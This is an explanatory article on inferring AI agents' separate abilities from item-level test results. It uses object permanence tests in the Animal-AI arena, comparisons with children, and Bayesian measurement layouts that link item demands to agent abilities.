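# Cognitive profiling of AI agents: inferring abilities from item-by-item test results

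## What a cognitive profile is and what an average score leaves out

Cognitive profiling evaluates an artificial agent by estimating the separate abilities behind its test results, rather than averaging the results. These abilities include how far the agent can navigate, how well it remembers a location, and whether it behaves as though an object still exists when it cannot perceive it (*object permanence*). The method borrows from the psychology of humans and other animals. Researchers have applied it to agents that move through simulated 3D arenas, to groups of game-playing agents and to language models. They aim to explain why an agent failed and to predict how it will do on a new task.

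An *item* is one test question or situation, which the agent passes or fails. A *battery* is a set of items for measuring one or more abilities, and the *aggregate score* is the average result over all items. An *ability*, or *capability*, is a property of the agent that testers cannot observe directly and that determines how demanding an item the agent can pass. *Demand* is how much of a given ability an item requires, measured on the same scale as the ability. If the demand is the distance to a reward, the ability is roughly the greatest distance at which the agent can reach it.

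An agent's *cognitive profile* is the set of its estimated abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) also includes biases, such as a preference for turning left, and a robustness value for the variation that nothing else explains. Two agents with equal abilities can therefore have different profiles if one is more erratic.

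*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. Anyone who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict that she will fail at three. Her success rate over all her attempts, say 85%, is nearly useless for prediction unless we also know how high the bar was each time. The makers of benchmarks (the standard public test sets on which developers compare AI systems) rarely state how demanding each item is. Prunty and colleagues admit that the comparison is a simplification. A real agent's chance of success usually falls gradually as demand rises, and the ability estimate marks where on the scale this fall happens.

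### Performance and capability

Performance is how an agent did on a particular test, while capability is what the agent can do. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Cambridge researcher John Burden illustrates the difference with mazes. An evaluator interested in performance reports the percentage of mazes the agent solved, while one interested in capability might report the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. Switching to easier mazes raises the percentage but should not change the maximum size.

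*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to Noam Chomsky in 1965 and applies it to language models. A model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A test-taker can also pass without the competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates both cases with a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Similarly, in a simulated arena, an agent that always runs to the nearest wall will sometimes find a reward behind it without having tracked the reward, and an agent that tracks the reward perfectly will still fail if it cannot climb a ramp in its way.

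*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts one philosophical account of what it means for a machine to have a capability that it does not show. On this account, a system can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". This works well for the anxious student but is harder to apply to a program, because it is unclear what would count as trying. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a capability as a latent, monotonic property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. "Latent" means that evaluators must infer the property, and "monotonic" means that having more of it never lowers the chance of success. Cognitive profiling mostly relies on this second kind of definition.

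An ability defined this way is a theoretical construct, and an evaluator can easily mistake it for a thing inside the machine. Burden discusses this mistake, which philosophers call the fallacy of reification. He answers that science uses many such constructs, including gravity, and that they are justified when people share an understanding of what they mean and the measurements are valid. For AI, he puts most weight on predictive validity, which is whether the construct predicts future results. In this sense, a profile is a hypothesis about an agent that results on new items can refute.

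### Two agents with the same score

In a hypothetical battery of 100 items, an agent must reach a reward. The reward stays visible in 60 items and disappears behind a wall before the agent can move in the other 40. Agent A passes every item with a visible reward and fails every item with a hidden one. Agent B passes 60% of each kind.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 60 visible items | 60 | 36 |
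| Passes on 40 hidden items | 0 | 24 |
| Aggregate score | 60% | 60% |
| Expected score if 90% of rewards are hidden | 10% | 60% |
| Expected score if 10% of rewards are hidden | 90% | 60% |

An agent's expected score in a new setting is the sum of its pass rates, each multiplied by the share of items of that kind. If 90% of rewards are hidden, A gets 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0% = 10%, and B gets 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 60% = 60%. In general, when *h* is the share of hidden rewards, A scores 1 − *h* and B scores 0.6 whatever *h* is. Their scores are equal only at *h* = 0.4, which is the mix in this battery. Neither agent is better overall, so someone choosing between them needs to know how often rewards will be hidden where the agent will work.

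The two agents also need different repairs. A's failures follow a rule, so its developer knows where to look for the fault. B's failures are unrelated to hiding, and may be random or follow some feature of the items that the tester did not record.

Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), make the same point with two self-driving cars that complete a similar share of their journeys safely. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in fog, while the other crashes occasionally in any weather, seemingly at random. They also show how easily the mix of items can change an average score. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 50 of 100 navigation trials, and the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of these, its score rises to 95% even though its navigation hasn't improved.

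This happens with deployed technology as well. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up policy article in *Science* by many of the same researchers, describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. Testing only on light-skinned faces would have made the same system look far better.

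Burnell and colleagues (2022) tested how much an average leaves out in practice. They took 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in a simulated arena with tasks from animal psychology, and looked at 99 of the simplest items, in which an agent had to fetch a reward in the open. They labelled each item with the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They then held back a quarter of the results and tried to predict them. Predictions based on each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time. A decision-tree model given the three features and the agent's identity was wrong 20.6% of the time, and adding the remaining features only reduced this to 19.7%.

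That is a real gain from three crude labels. But the held-back results came from the same competition, so the comparison does not test a shift to a different mix of items, which is the case that matters most to the argument. The same data also offer some support for averages. Burnell and colleagues sorted items into cells by reward size and distance, took the success rate in each cell and averaged those rates. This measure resists changes in the mix because each cell counts once, even if a thousand easy items are added to it. Across the 68 agents, it correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so the plain average ranked the entrants of this competition almost as well. The plain average was much worse at predicting which items a given agent would fail. Two entrants, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates, but Sparklemotion's failures were scattered over the whole range,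 while Juohmaru did well whenever rewards were large and close, so someone deploying an agent might well prefer Juohmaru.

### Why subtotals by category help only partly

One remedy is to report a separate score for each category of item. This would have distinguished A from B, and it sometimes helps with real benchmarks. MMLU is a widely used set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions for language models, about 78% of them outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found that choosing the top 50 of 1,000 models by overall average leaves out roughly 22% of the models that a STEM score would have picked. The difference is milder than the one between A and B, because STEM and non-STEM ability correlate at 0.965 across the 1,000 models, so a model that is strong in one is nearly always strong in the other.

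Subtotals can mislead when categories differ in difficulty. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another. This doesn't show that the system is better at the second, because the items there may be easier. A subtotal is still an average, so it depends on the mix of items in its category. The comparison above between visible and hidden rewards relied on the unstated assumption that the two sets of items were otherwise alike. If the hidden rewards were also further away, an agent with perfect object permanence and a short range could produce exactly A's results.

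A single item can also test several abilities. Fetching a reward from behind a wall takes object permanence, memory and navigation. A tester who files the item under "object permanence" will count every navigation failure as a failure of object permanence. Burden and colleagues therefore describe each item by how much of each ability it requires, instead of assigning it to a category.

A category's label may also be wrong. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models alike. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed across the two categories as closely as within them. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One popular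 test of social bias ranked the models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests.

This may be because the labels are badly drawn, or because one general ability drives results on nearly everything and leaves little for the labels to separate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a general factor from their analysis. In either case, a table with separate columns for "reasoning" and "knowledge" would be less informative than it looks.

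### Locating the cause of a failure

If an item draws on several abilities, an evaluator cannot tell from a single failure which of them is missing, but can find out by comparing results across several tasks. Burden and colleagues describe an item in which a reward goes out of sight behind one of three walls, and the agent has to cross ramps to reach it. An agent that fails may lack object permanence, meaning that it does not behave as though the hidden reward still exists. It may also have forgotten which wall hid the reward, or been unable to make the journey. If the same agent does well on tasks with difficult routes and on tasks that tax its memory, poor navigation and poor memory become unlikely explanations, which leaves a lack of object permanence. The evaluator can then predict that the agent will fail on a new item with a high demand for object permanence, even if the route is short.

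They call this triangulation, and it requires navigation tasks at least as hard as the journey in the failed item, since success on a flat floor is poor evidence that an agent can handle ramps. The list of candidate causes must also be complete. If the agent avoids walls of a certain colour and nobody recorded the colour, the calculation will wrongly attribute the failure to poor object permanence. Finally, an agent that cannot get around at all will fail every hidden-reward item, whatever it understands about hidden objects, so Burnell and colleagues (2022) recommend testing object permanence only within the range where the agent is known to navigate well.

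Teachers and school testers have reasoned this way for decades. In *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment*, Mislevy (1996) works through a test of subtraction with mixed numbers, where each problem requires a known combination of five skills. One pupil solves most of the problems that don't require simplifying a fraction and misses most of those that do. From these answers, Mislevy calculates that the pupil almost certainly lacks that skill and probably has at least three of the other four. A total score would have shown only that the pupil's result was mediocre.

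Another of his examples shows how counting right answers can mislead. Children predict which way a balance beam will tip. The youngest children who follow any rule look only at the weights, so in theory they are always right on problems where the heavier side goes down despite being closer to the pivot. Older children understand more, because they have realised that distance matters, but they cannot yet combine it with weight. They guess, and in theory get only one in three of these same problems right. No single "amount of ability" fits these items, but passing them while failing simpler problems about distance identifies the younger child's rule quite well.

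### Where the method comes from

Mislevy's field, psychometrics, has treated the relation between a person's ability and their observed score as its central problem since at least the middle of the twentieth century. Most of its techniques estimate abilities by comparing many test-takers with one another. Researchers who study animal cognition and child development seldom have that many subjects. Burden and colleagues explain that these researchers compensate by systematically varying the relevant features of a task, so that one individual's results can be informative on their own. This second approach suits AI agents, which can complete thousands of items, unlike any animal or child.

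Evaluators lacked the data. Burnell and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They blame a culture of leaderboards, tight page limits at conferences, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. They ask researchers to break results down by the features that affect performance, to build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and to publish a description of every item along with its result. They acknowledge that labelling items takes labour and expertise, and that anyone who slices results into enough small groups will find patterns that are due to chance. They therefore advise using many varied items and naming the important features in advance where possible.

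Three years later, the request was still largely unmet. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding item results once they have computed the average. It also introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Such an archive supplies the passes and failures, but turning them into a profile still requires working out what each item demands, or designing items whose demands are known from the start.

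## Building tests that isolate one ability: the case of object permanence

Designing such items is harder for object permanence than for navigation, because an agent can only show object permanence by also using other abilities. It may fail because of poor memory or navigation, as in the earlier example with three walls and ramps.

A pass can also be misleading. Burden and colleagues describe a reward that rolls left behind a wall, fully out of sight. An agent without object permanence may still fetch it, because in training it often earned rewards by going forward a few steps and then turning left. Repeating the test doesn't help, since each agent will probably do the same thing again. The tester needs other tests, for which the competing explanations predict different results.

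Psychologists who study animals have worked on this problem for about a century. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three principles behind the psychologists' experiments. The animal must already have the basic functions that the task takes for granted, such as moving about and wanting food. Success must require the skill under study in addition to those functions. The experimenter must remove or control for anything else that could help, such as the smell of food in a maze. The first principle causes the most trouble with machines. A monkey wants food and can walk to it, but a trained agent may be unable to get round a wall, so testers have to measure the basic functions instead of assuming them.

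### The Animal-AI environment and its competition

Animal-AI is a virtual animal laboratory simulated in 3D. The agent is a ball one unit across in a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units. At each time step it receives an image of the view ahead and its own speed, then chooses one of nine actions. It can push forward, push backward or do neither, while turning six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all. Green and yellow balls are rewards, and touching a green one also ends the trial. Touching a red ball or a red area of floor, called lava, ends the trial in failure. The agent loses a little of its score at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

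Designers can add opaque or transparent walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks to the arena. A text file sets the position and size of each object, so designers can change one property without changing anything else, and a program can generate thousands of variants. To test object permanence, designers can freeze the agent at the start, so that it watches the reward disappear before it can move, or switch off the lights, which replaces the agent's view with a black image for a set time.

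The environment's first large use was the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, whose simplest items appeared in the previous section. More than 60 teams submitted agents, which faced 300 tasks in three variants each. The teams had the arena and a list of the objects in it, but the organisers kept the tasks secret because an agent can do well on situations like those in its training by exploiting accidental regularities, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The tasks formed ten levels, from fetching food in the open to using tools. Level 8 tested object permanence and working memory.

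In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with the 30 entrants that could reliably fetch food in the open. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which required fetching food and choosing the better of several visible rewards, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. No entrant's average score on the object permanence level reached the pass mark.

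That is weak evidence that the entrants lacked object permanence. None passed level 3 on average either, and level 3 only requires getting around or over fixed obstacles, so poor navigation could explain both results. The object permanence level also had only four tasks in this comparison, with no matching versions in which the reward stayed in view.

The same data contained signs of shortcuts. The entrants' results on a simple food-fetching task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, which should make no difference to an agent that can navigate. Two maze tasks differed only in where the agent and the reward started, but compared with a similar maze from an earlier level, the entrants' results differed on only one of them.

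Training on the tasks themselves did not solve the problem. In a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained two standard learning algorithms on one variant of every task and tested them on all 900 variants. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) adjusts an agent's behaviour towards actions that have earned rewards. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings. After 25 million training steps, Dreamer-v3 would have finished 25th in the competition and PPO 61st out of 64, one place below an agent that acted at random. Every agent had difficulty with three levels, including object permanence, and so did the children. Children of this age have object permanence, so their difficulty must come from something else in those tasks.

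### Three ways to hide a reward

The O-PIAAGETS battery (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: GEneralisable Test Suites) addresses these ambiguities. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues presented it in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). Its name is a pun on Jean Piaget, who studied object permanence in infants. The full battery has over 13,000 items that require object permanence and more than 250,000 simpler ones that do not. Burden and colleagues (2023) used 2,188 items in their study. Those that require object permanence come from three experiments.

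The *three-cup task* adapts a test for apes and other primates in which an experimenter hides food under one of three identical cups. In the arena version, the agent watches a reward drop behind one of three walls. To reach it, the agent must climb the correct ramp, sometimes avoiding lava on the way. The agent cannot leave a compartment once it has entered, so it cannot search all three in turn. An agent that can use ramps but picks one at random will pass a third of the time. The control items have the same layout, but the walls are transparent or missing, so the reward stays in sight. An agent that also fails these has some other problem, perhaps with the ramps or the lava.

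In the *grid task*, the agent stands at the top of a large ramp and watches the reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It must then drop into that hole. More holes make a lucky guess less likely. There are no walls to hide the reward, so a habit of looking behind walls doesn't help. In the control items, the holes are too shallow to hide the reward.

An agent can still pass both tasks by going to where it last saw the reward and looking around from there, without otherwise acting as though the hidden reward exists. This strategy fails in the *chick task*, which is based on an experiment with day-old chicks, because the place where the reward was last visible can only be reached by going into lava. The reward rolls away from the agent, the lights go out, and in the dark the reward veers to one side and stops behind a wall. When the lights come back on, the agent can see that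 the reward could be in only one place, because the other side has either no wall or one too low to hide it. In the control items, the reward rolls to one side and stays in view.

The chick task also has a weakness, since an agent that always goes behind the largest wall will pass many of its items. This strategy fails on the cup tasks, where the three walls are equally wide, and on the grid tasks. Testing agents on both kinds of task therefore exposes shortcuts that work on only one.

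| | Three cups | Grid | Chick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items requiring object permanence (2023 study) | 359 | 191 | 36 |
| Chance of a correct blind guess | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4, 8 or 12 | 1 in 2 |
| Routine that fails | Go behind the largest wall | Go behind the largest wall | Go to where the reward was last visible |
| Routine that can succeed | Go to where the reward was last visible | Go to where the reward was last visible | Go behind the largest wall |
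| Control items | Transparent walls or none | Shallow holes | Reward stays in view |

Burden and colleagues list 239 controls for the cups, 239 for the grid and 1,195 for the chick task. Another 521 basic items test whether the agent can approach a visible reward, climb ramps and avoid lava. The published counts overlap, so they add up to more than the total of 2,188.

### From recorded features to demands

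Each item comes with a description of the features that might make it harder. The main ones in the 2023 study were these:

| Feature | Range | Ability it tests | Unit of that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the reward is hidden | 0 to 4 | Memory | Seconds |
| Number of alternative hiding places | 1 to 11 | Object permanence | Seconds × places |
| Distance to the reward | 0 to 56 | Navigation on flat ground | Arena units |
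| Size of the reward | 0.5 to 4 | Vision | Arena units |
| Ramps, lava, platforms | Present or absent | Handling each of these | Probability of success |

The record also includes whether the reward is to the left, to the right or straight ahead. This can reveal an agent that prefers one side, but it is not a demand, because neither side is harder in itself.

A feature can serve as a demand only if items get harder as its value rises. Distance already meets this condition. It is measured as steps forward plus steps sideways, so a reward 20 units ahead and 10 to the left is 30 units away. Size does not, because smaller rewards are harder to see. Burden and colleagues subtract it from 5, so a reward of size 4 has a demand of 1 and a reward of size 0.5 has a demand of 4.5. Each ability is measured in the same unit as its demand. If an agent's memory ability is 3 seconds, memory should rarely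 cause it to fail when a reward disappears for one second, and it should have about a 50% chance of remembering the reward after three. Ramps, lava and platforms have no such scale, so the ability is the agent's chance of getting past one.

Cognitive scientists usually treat object permanence as present or absent, and there is no accepted scale for it. Burden and colleagues describe its demand as the number of seconds a reward is hidden multiplied by the number of possible hiding places. A reward hidden for two seconds with three possible places would have a demand of 6, and the hardest items would have a demand of 44. On this scale, one second among eight places is exactly as demanding as four seconds among two, which is an untested assumption. The formula in their appendix instead uses the maximum of four seconds for every item, so the demand rises only with the number of places, and the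 time hidden counts only towards memory. That may be the better choice, because two abilities that depend on the same feature are hard to tell apart.

### Rules for building a battery

O-PIAAGETS suggests some general rules for test design, partly through its faults. One is that the features of the items have to vary independently of one another. Suppose every visible reward is 10 units away and every hidden one is 30 units away. An agent with object permanence and a range of 20 units will pass the visible items and fail the hidden ones, and so will an agent with unlimited range but no object permanence. Adding hidden rewards at 10 units and visible ones at 30 distinguishes the two agents. The first will pass the near hidden items and fail the far visible ones, while the second will do the reverse.

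O-PIAAGETS breaks this rule in at least one place. The cup task is the only one of its three hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so an agent that can handle hidden rewards only in the cup task will look like one that cannot handle platforms. Burden and colleagues' model made this mistake with one of their simulated agents.

The items should also cover the range in which the agent starts to fail. If the longest hiding time is four seconds, an agent that passes every item might have a memory of five seconds or five hours, and the battery cannot show which. Items far beyond an agent's limit are equally uninformative. Burden and colleagues suggest concentrating on items near the agent's threshold, although this differs between agents and a designer cannot locate it without a first round of testing. They also recommend estimating the simple abilities, each from its own subset of items, before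 moving on to tasks that combine them.

Every supporting skill needs its own controls. A good control changes only the feature under study, which is hard to achieve. For example, keeping the reward in view removes the need for object permanence, but it also removes the need for memory. If an agent passes with shallow holes, where the reward stays visible, and fails with deep ones, it could lack object permanence or have a poor memory. Varying how long the reward is hidden can help to separate these causes, because a forgetful agent should still pass when the reward disappears only briefly, while an agent without object permanence should fail even then.

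The number of items of each kind also matters. Among the items that require object permanence, there are about ten times as many cup items as chick items, but only the chick items expose an agent that merely goes to where it last saw the reward. Such an agent can fail all 36 chick items and still have an excellent total score, and Burden and colleagues report that their model gave misleading results for simulated agents of this kind. Designers could include more of the decisive items or give them more weight.

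All of this takes a great deal of labour and knowledge of the field, which Burden and colleagues regard as the biggest obstacle to the approach. There is also an objection to the aim of isolating an ability. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of how AI systems deal with objects and concludes that benchmarks can detect separate skills, such as picking out an object from its background, but not whether a system fails to combine them. It argues that when a test gives the system information it would normally have to work out with another skill, the designers have done the hard part for it.

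The objection is sound against tests that strip a task down to a single step, but weaker against matched controls. O-PIAAGETS isolates object permanence by comparing two complete tasks, and the agent still has to see, choose and move for itself in both.

### Learning agents, children and a rule-follower without memory

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the three tasks and their controls to agents that learn by trial and error. They trained five PPO and five Dreamer-v3 agents, each on a different selection of items. The first of each kind trained only on basic tasks. The third also trained on all the control items, and the fourth on samples of control and hidden-reward items. They then tested the agents on 4,202 items, of which 1,830 required object permanence. Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played 51 of these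 with a hand-held controller.

The study included two baselines, a group of agents that acted at random and an agent that followed a few fixed rules. The rule-based agent approached any reward in view, moved away from lava and went round walls. It could not remember anything it had seen, so it could not have object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues would count a result as robust evidence of object permanence only if the agent being tested beat both baselines.

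The table shows the percentage of items passed by the children, the comparison agents and some of the trained agents.

| | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Rule-follower | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
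| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The grid gives the clearest result. Dreamer 3 matched the children when the reward was visible but passed only 6% of the items when it was hidden, while the children's results hardly changed. Practice could explain part of Dreamer 3's drop, since it had trained on the visible items and never on the hidden ones. But Dreamer 1, which had trained on neither, still fell from 44% to 4%. The rule-follower, which has no memory by design, fell from 58% to 4%.

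The cup items provide almost no evidence about object permanence in the trained agents. None of the ten passed more than 7% of the items in which the reward was visible, so they would have failed the hidden ones whether or not they had object permanence. Most of the failures probably happened before the agent chose a ramp. That would also explain why the random agents passed only 7% of the hidden cup items, when guessing among the ramps would give a third.

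In the chick task, the rule-follower passed 49% of the hidden items without any memory. A tester who had only that figure might have credited the rule-follower with some object permanence. Dreamer 4 did almost equally well with hidden and visible rewards, but it scored about 25%, well below the rule-follower. Similar scores on hidden and visible items are therefore not evidence of object permanence either.

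Each child played only one cup control, and the children did worse on it than on the hidden items. The difference was not statistically significant, but a single item is a poor check on whether small children can manage the ramps. Among the trained agents, those that trained only on basic tasks passed at least 75% of them, while every agent with further training passed less than 40%, and most did worse than the random agents. An agent can evidently lose a supporting skill while it learns something else, which is a reason to run the controls again after every round of training.

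Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. They limit this conclusion to the training and settings they used. They did not correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons.

### Language models, video models and robots

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, put language models in control of the Animal-AI agent. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 competition tasks that the older children had played, with three attempts at each. The models received an image of the arena and replied with short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward 10 units. They could also write out their reasoning before acting.

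The models completed some tasks on the first two levels but only occasionally passed those on the object permanence level. On that level they scored about the same as the ten best competition entrants, but both groups were so close to zero that a real difference might not show. The children did better on every level. Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example to the instructions and repeated the first three levels, where a change could still show. The example made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved on two levels.

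These results are weak evidence about object permanence in language models, even those of 2024. The models took no control tests that matched the hidden-reward tests but kept the reward visible, and many of their failures came from steering. The agent often lined up almost correctly, rolled past the reward and had to turn back, and each attempt was limited to 30 scripts. A model also received only one image after each script, so if a reward rolled behind a wall while the agent was turning, the model would never have seen it disappear, and object permanence could not have helped. Developers have since replaced all three models several times, so the scores are best used as an early baseline. Mecattaf and colleagues propose running O-PIAAGETS as a next step.

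Another way to avoid the steering problem is to have the model judge videos. In GRASP, a benchmark that Jassim and colleagues published in 2024, the model judges whether the events in videos from a physics simulator are plausible. In some of the videos, an object vanishes after it passes behind something. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the video-reading models of the time did no better than chance. A drawback of this format is that a blind guess is right half the time if plausible and implausible videos are equally common. It also tests whether a model can recognise an impossible event when asked, not whether it acts as though a hidden object is still there.

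Robots that work with people face a harder version of the problem because hidden objects can move. Someone may put a part in a box and carry the box away, so the part is no longer where it was last visible. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning*, gave tracking systems a record of the actions performed on an object before it disappeared, such as being placed in a carrier. They tested how well the systems located a target object in 1,371 synthetic videos. The extra information improved both systems with hand-written rules and purely neural ones. Robots also used the method while assembling a gearbox in an industrial setting.

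Rutar and colleagues' objection applies here because the action labels supply part of the answer. If the robot moved the object itself, the labels give it no unfair help, since it already has a record of its own actions. But if a person moved the object, the robot first has to recognise what the person did, and a test that provides the label leaves that step out.

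## Inferring one agent's abilities from its passes and failures

After an agent takes a test battery, an evaluator has a list of its passes and failures and a record of what each item demanded. Burden and colleagues turn these into a profile with a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that relates an item's demands and an agent's abilities to the agent's chance of passing. An evaluator who knows the abilities can use the model to calculate the chance of passing a new item, and one who has the results can use it to calculate which abilities best account for them. Evaluators calculate each agent's abilities separately, so the method works even when there is only one agent to test.

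### The parts of a layout

A measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it, and the arrows never form a loop. Some arrows start from the item's features, which the evaluator already knows, such as the distance to the reward, and the others start from the agent's profile, which the evaluator wants to infer.

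Besides abilities, the profile contains biases and a measure of robustness, usually a single noise level. More of an ability never lowers performance, but a bias helps on some items and hurts on others. For example, an agent that prefers to turn right does well when rewards are on the right and badly when they are on the left.

The arrows from an ability and its demand both point to a partial performance, which is the chance that the agent copes with one aspect of the item, such as seeing the reward. The partial performances combine into the chance of passing the whole item. Nobody observes the partial performances, only the final pass or fail.

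A *linking function* is the formula that says how one quantity depends on others. The most common one starts from the *margin*, which is the agent's ability minus the item's demand, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function σ:

chance of success = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals demand, the margin is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. Its chance of success rises to 73% at a margin of 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3, and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at margins of −1, −2 and −3. Item response theory, a standard family of models in educational testing, uses the same curve but has to estimate each item's difficulty, whereas a layout derives it from the item's recorded features.

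The choice of units affects the model's predictions because the chance of success always falls from 95% to 5% over a six-unit increase in demand. Distances in the object permanence battery O-PIAAGETS run up to 56 units, so a six-unit drop-off is fairly sharp. In the competition data discussed below, distances run only from 0 to 5.3, so the same drop-off is wider than the entire range. An evaluator who rescales a feature without adjusting the formula therefore changes how abruptly the predicted chance of success falls.

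Features that are either present or absent, such as ramps, need a different formula. If *a* is the agent's chance of getting past a ramp and *b* is 1 when there is a ramp and 0 when there isn't, the partial performance is 1 − (1 − *a*) × *b*. This equals *a* with a ramp and 1 without one, so items without ramps provide no information about the agent's ability to handle ramps.

### Combining several abilities

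When an item needs several abilities, the layout's designer must decide how they combine. Burden and colleagues multiply the partial performances, so an agent that sees the reward 80% of the time and can reach it 50% of the time gets it 40% of the time. Multiplying suits tasks where every ability is necessary, because even excellent navigation does not help an agent that cannot see where to go.

Their layout for O-PIAAGETS has seven abilities, one side bias and one noise level. It multiplies the chances of handling ramps, lava, platforms and flat ground to get navigation performance, then multiplies that by the partial performances for vision and object permanence. Object permanence performance is itself a product, of memory performance and this expression:

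σ(48.4 − (48.4 − (object permanence ability − 4 × places)) × hidden)

Here, 48.4 is the top of the ability scale, "places" is the number of alternative hiding places, and "hidden" is 1 if something hides the reward and 0 otherwise. When the reward is in view, the expression becomes σ(48.4), which is practically 1, so object permanence has almost no effect on the result. When the reward is hidden, it becomes σ(ability − 4 × places). An agent with an ability of 20 then has a 98% chance of success on this part of the task with four places, 50% with five and 2% with six. So although the scale is continuous, object permanence in this model is almost a cut-off in the number of places an agent can deal with.

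Other tasks let a strong ability make up for a weak one. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone who compensates for a poor memory for intentions by planning carefully. The simplest rule for such tasks averages the margins and applies the logistic function to the average. Prunty and colleagues use a *soft minimum*, which can be set anywhere between this average and the opposite extreme, where only the weakest ability counts:

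z = α − (1/τ) × ln[ (1/K) × Σ e^(−τ × m) ]

The chance of passing is σ(*z*). The sum runs over the *K* abilities that the item requires, *m* is the agent's margin on each ability, and α is a constant that raises or lowers the chance of passing each item. τ controls how far a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes the average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin.

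The rules can give very different predictions for the same agent. The table below shows the chance of passing with α set to zero.

| Rule | Margins of +3 and −1 | Margins of +1 and +1 | Seven margins of +3, one of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 26% | 53% | 19% |
| Average | 73% | 73% | 92% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 42% | 73% | 72% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | 34% | 73% | 51% |
| Smallest margin only | 27% | 73% | 27% |

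Multiplying the probabilities for each ability lowers the predicted pass rate on items that need more abilities. An agent with a margin of 1 on every ability is predicted to pass 73% of the items that need one ability, 53% of those that need two and only 8% of those that need eight. This is right if each ability is a separate opportunity to fail, but the predictions are too low if the abilities overlap.

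The soft minimum has the reverse problem. It averages over all the abilities an item needs, so many strong abilities can hide a weak one. At τ = 1, an agent that falls short on one ability passes 42% of the time if the item needs one other ability, and 72% if it needs seven others. Prunty and colleagues use τ = 1 on about 19,500 test questions for language models. Five of their eight abilities each apply to more than 90% of the questions, so the typical question involves many abilities, and a single weakness lowers the chance of passing in their model less than the term "minimum" suggests. They chose τ = 1 because it worked best on simulated agents, but real systems may combine their abilities differently.

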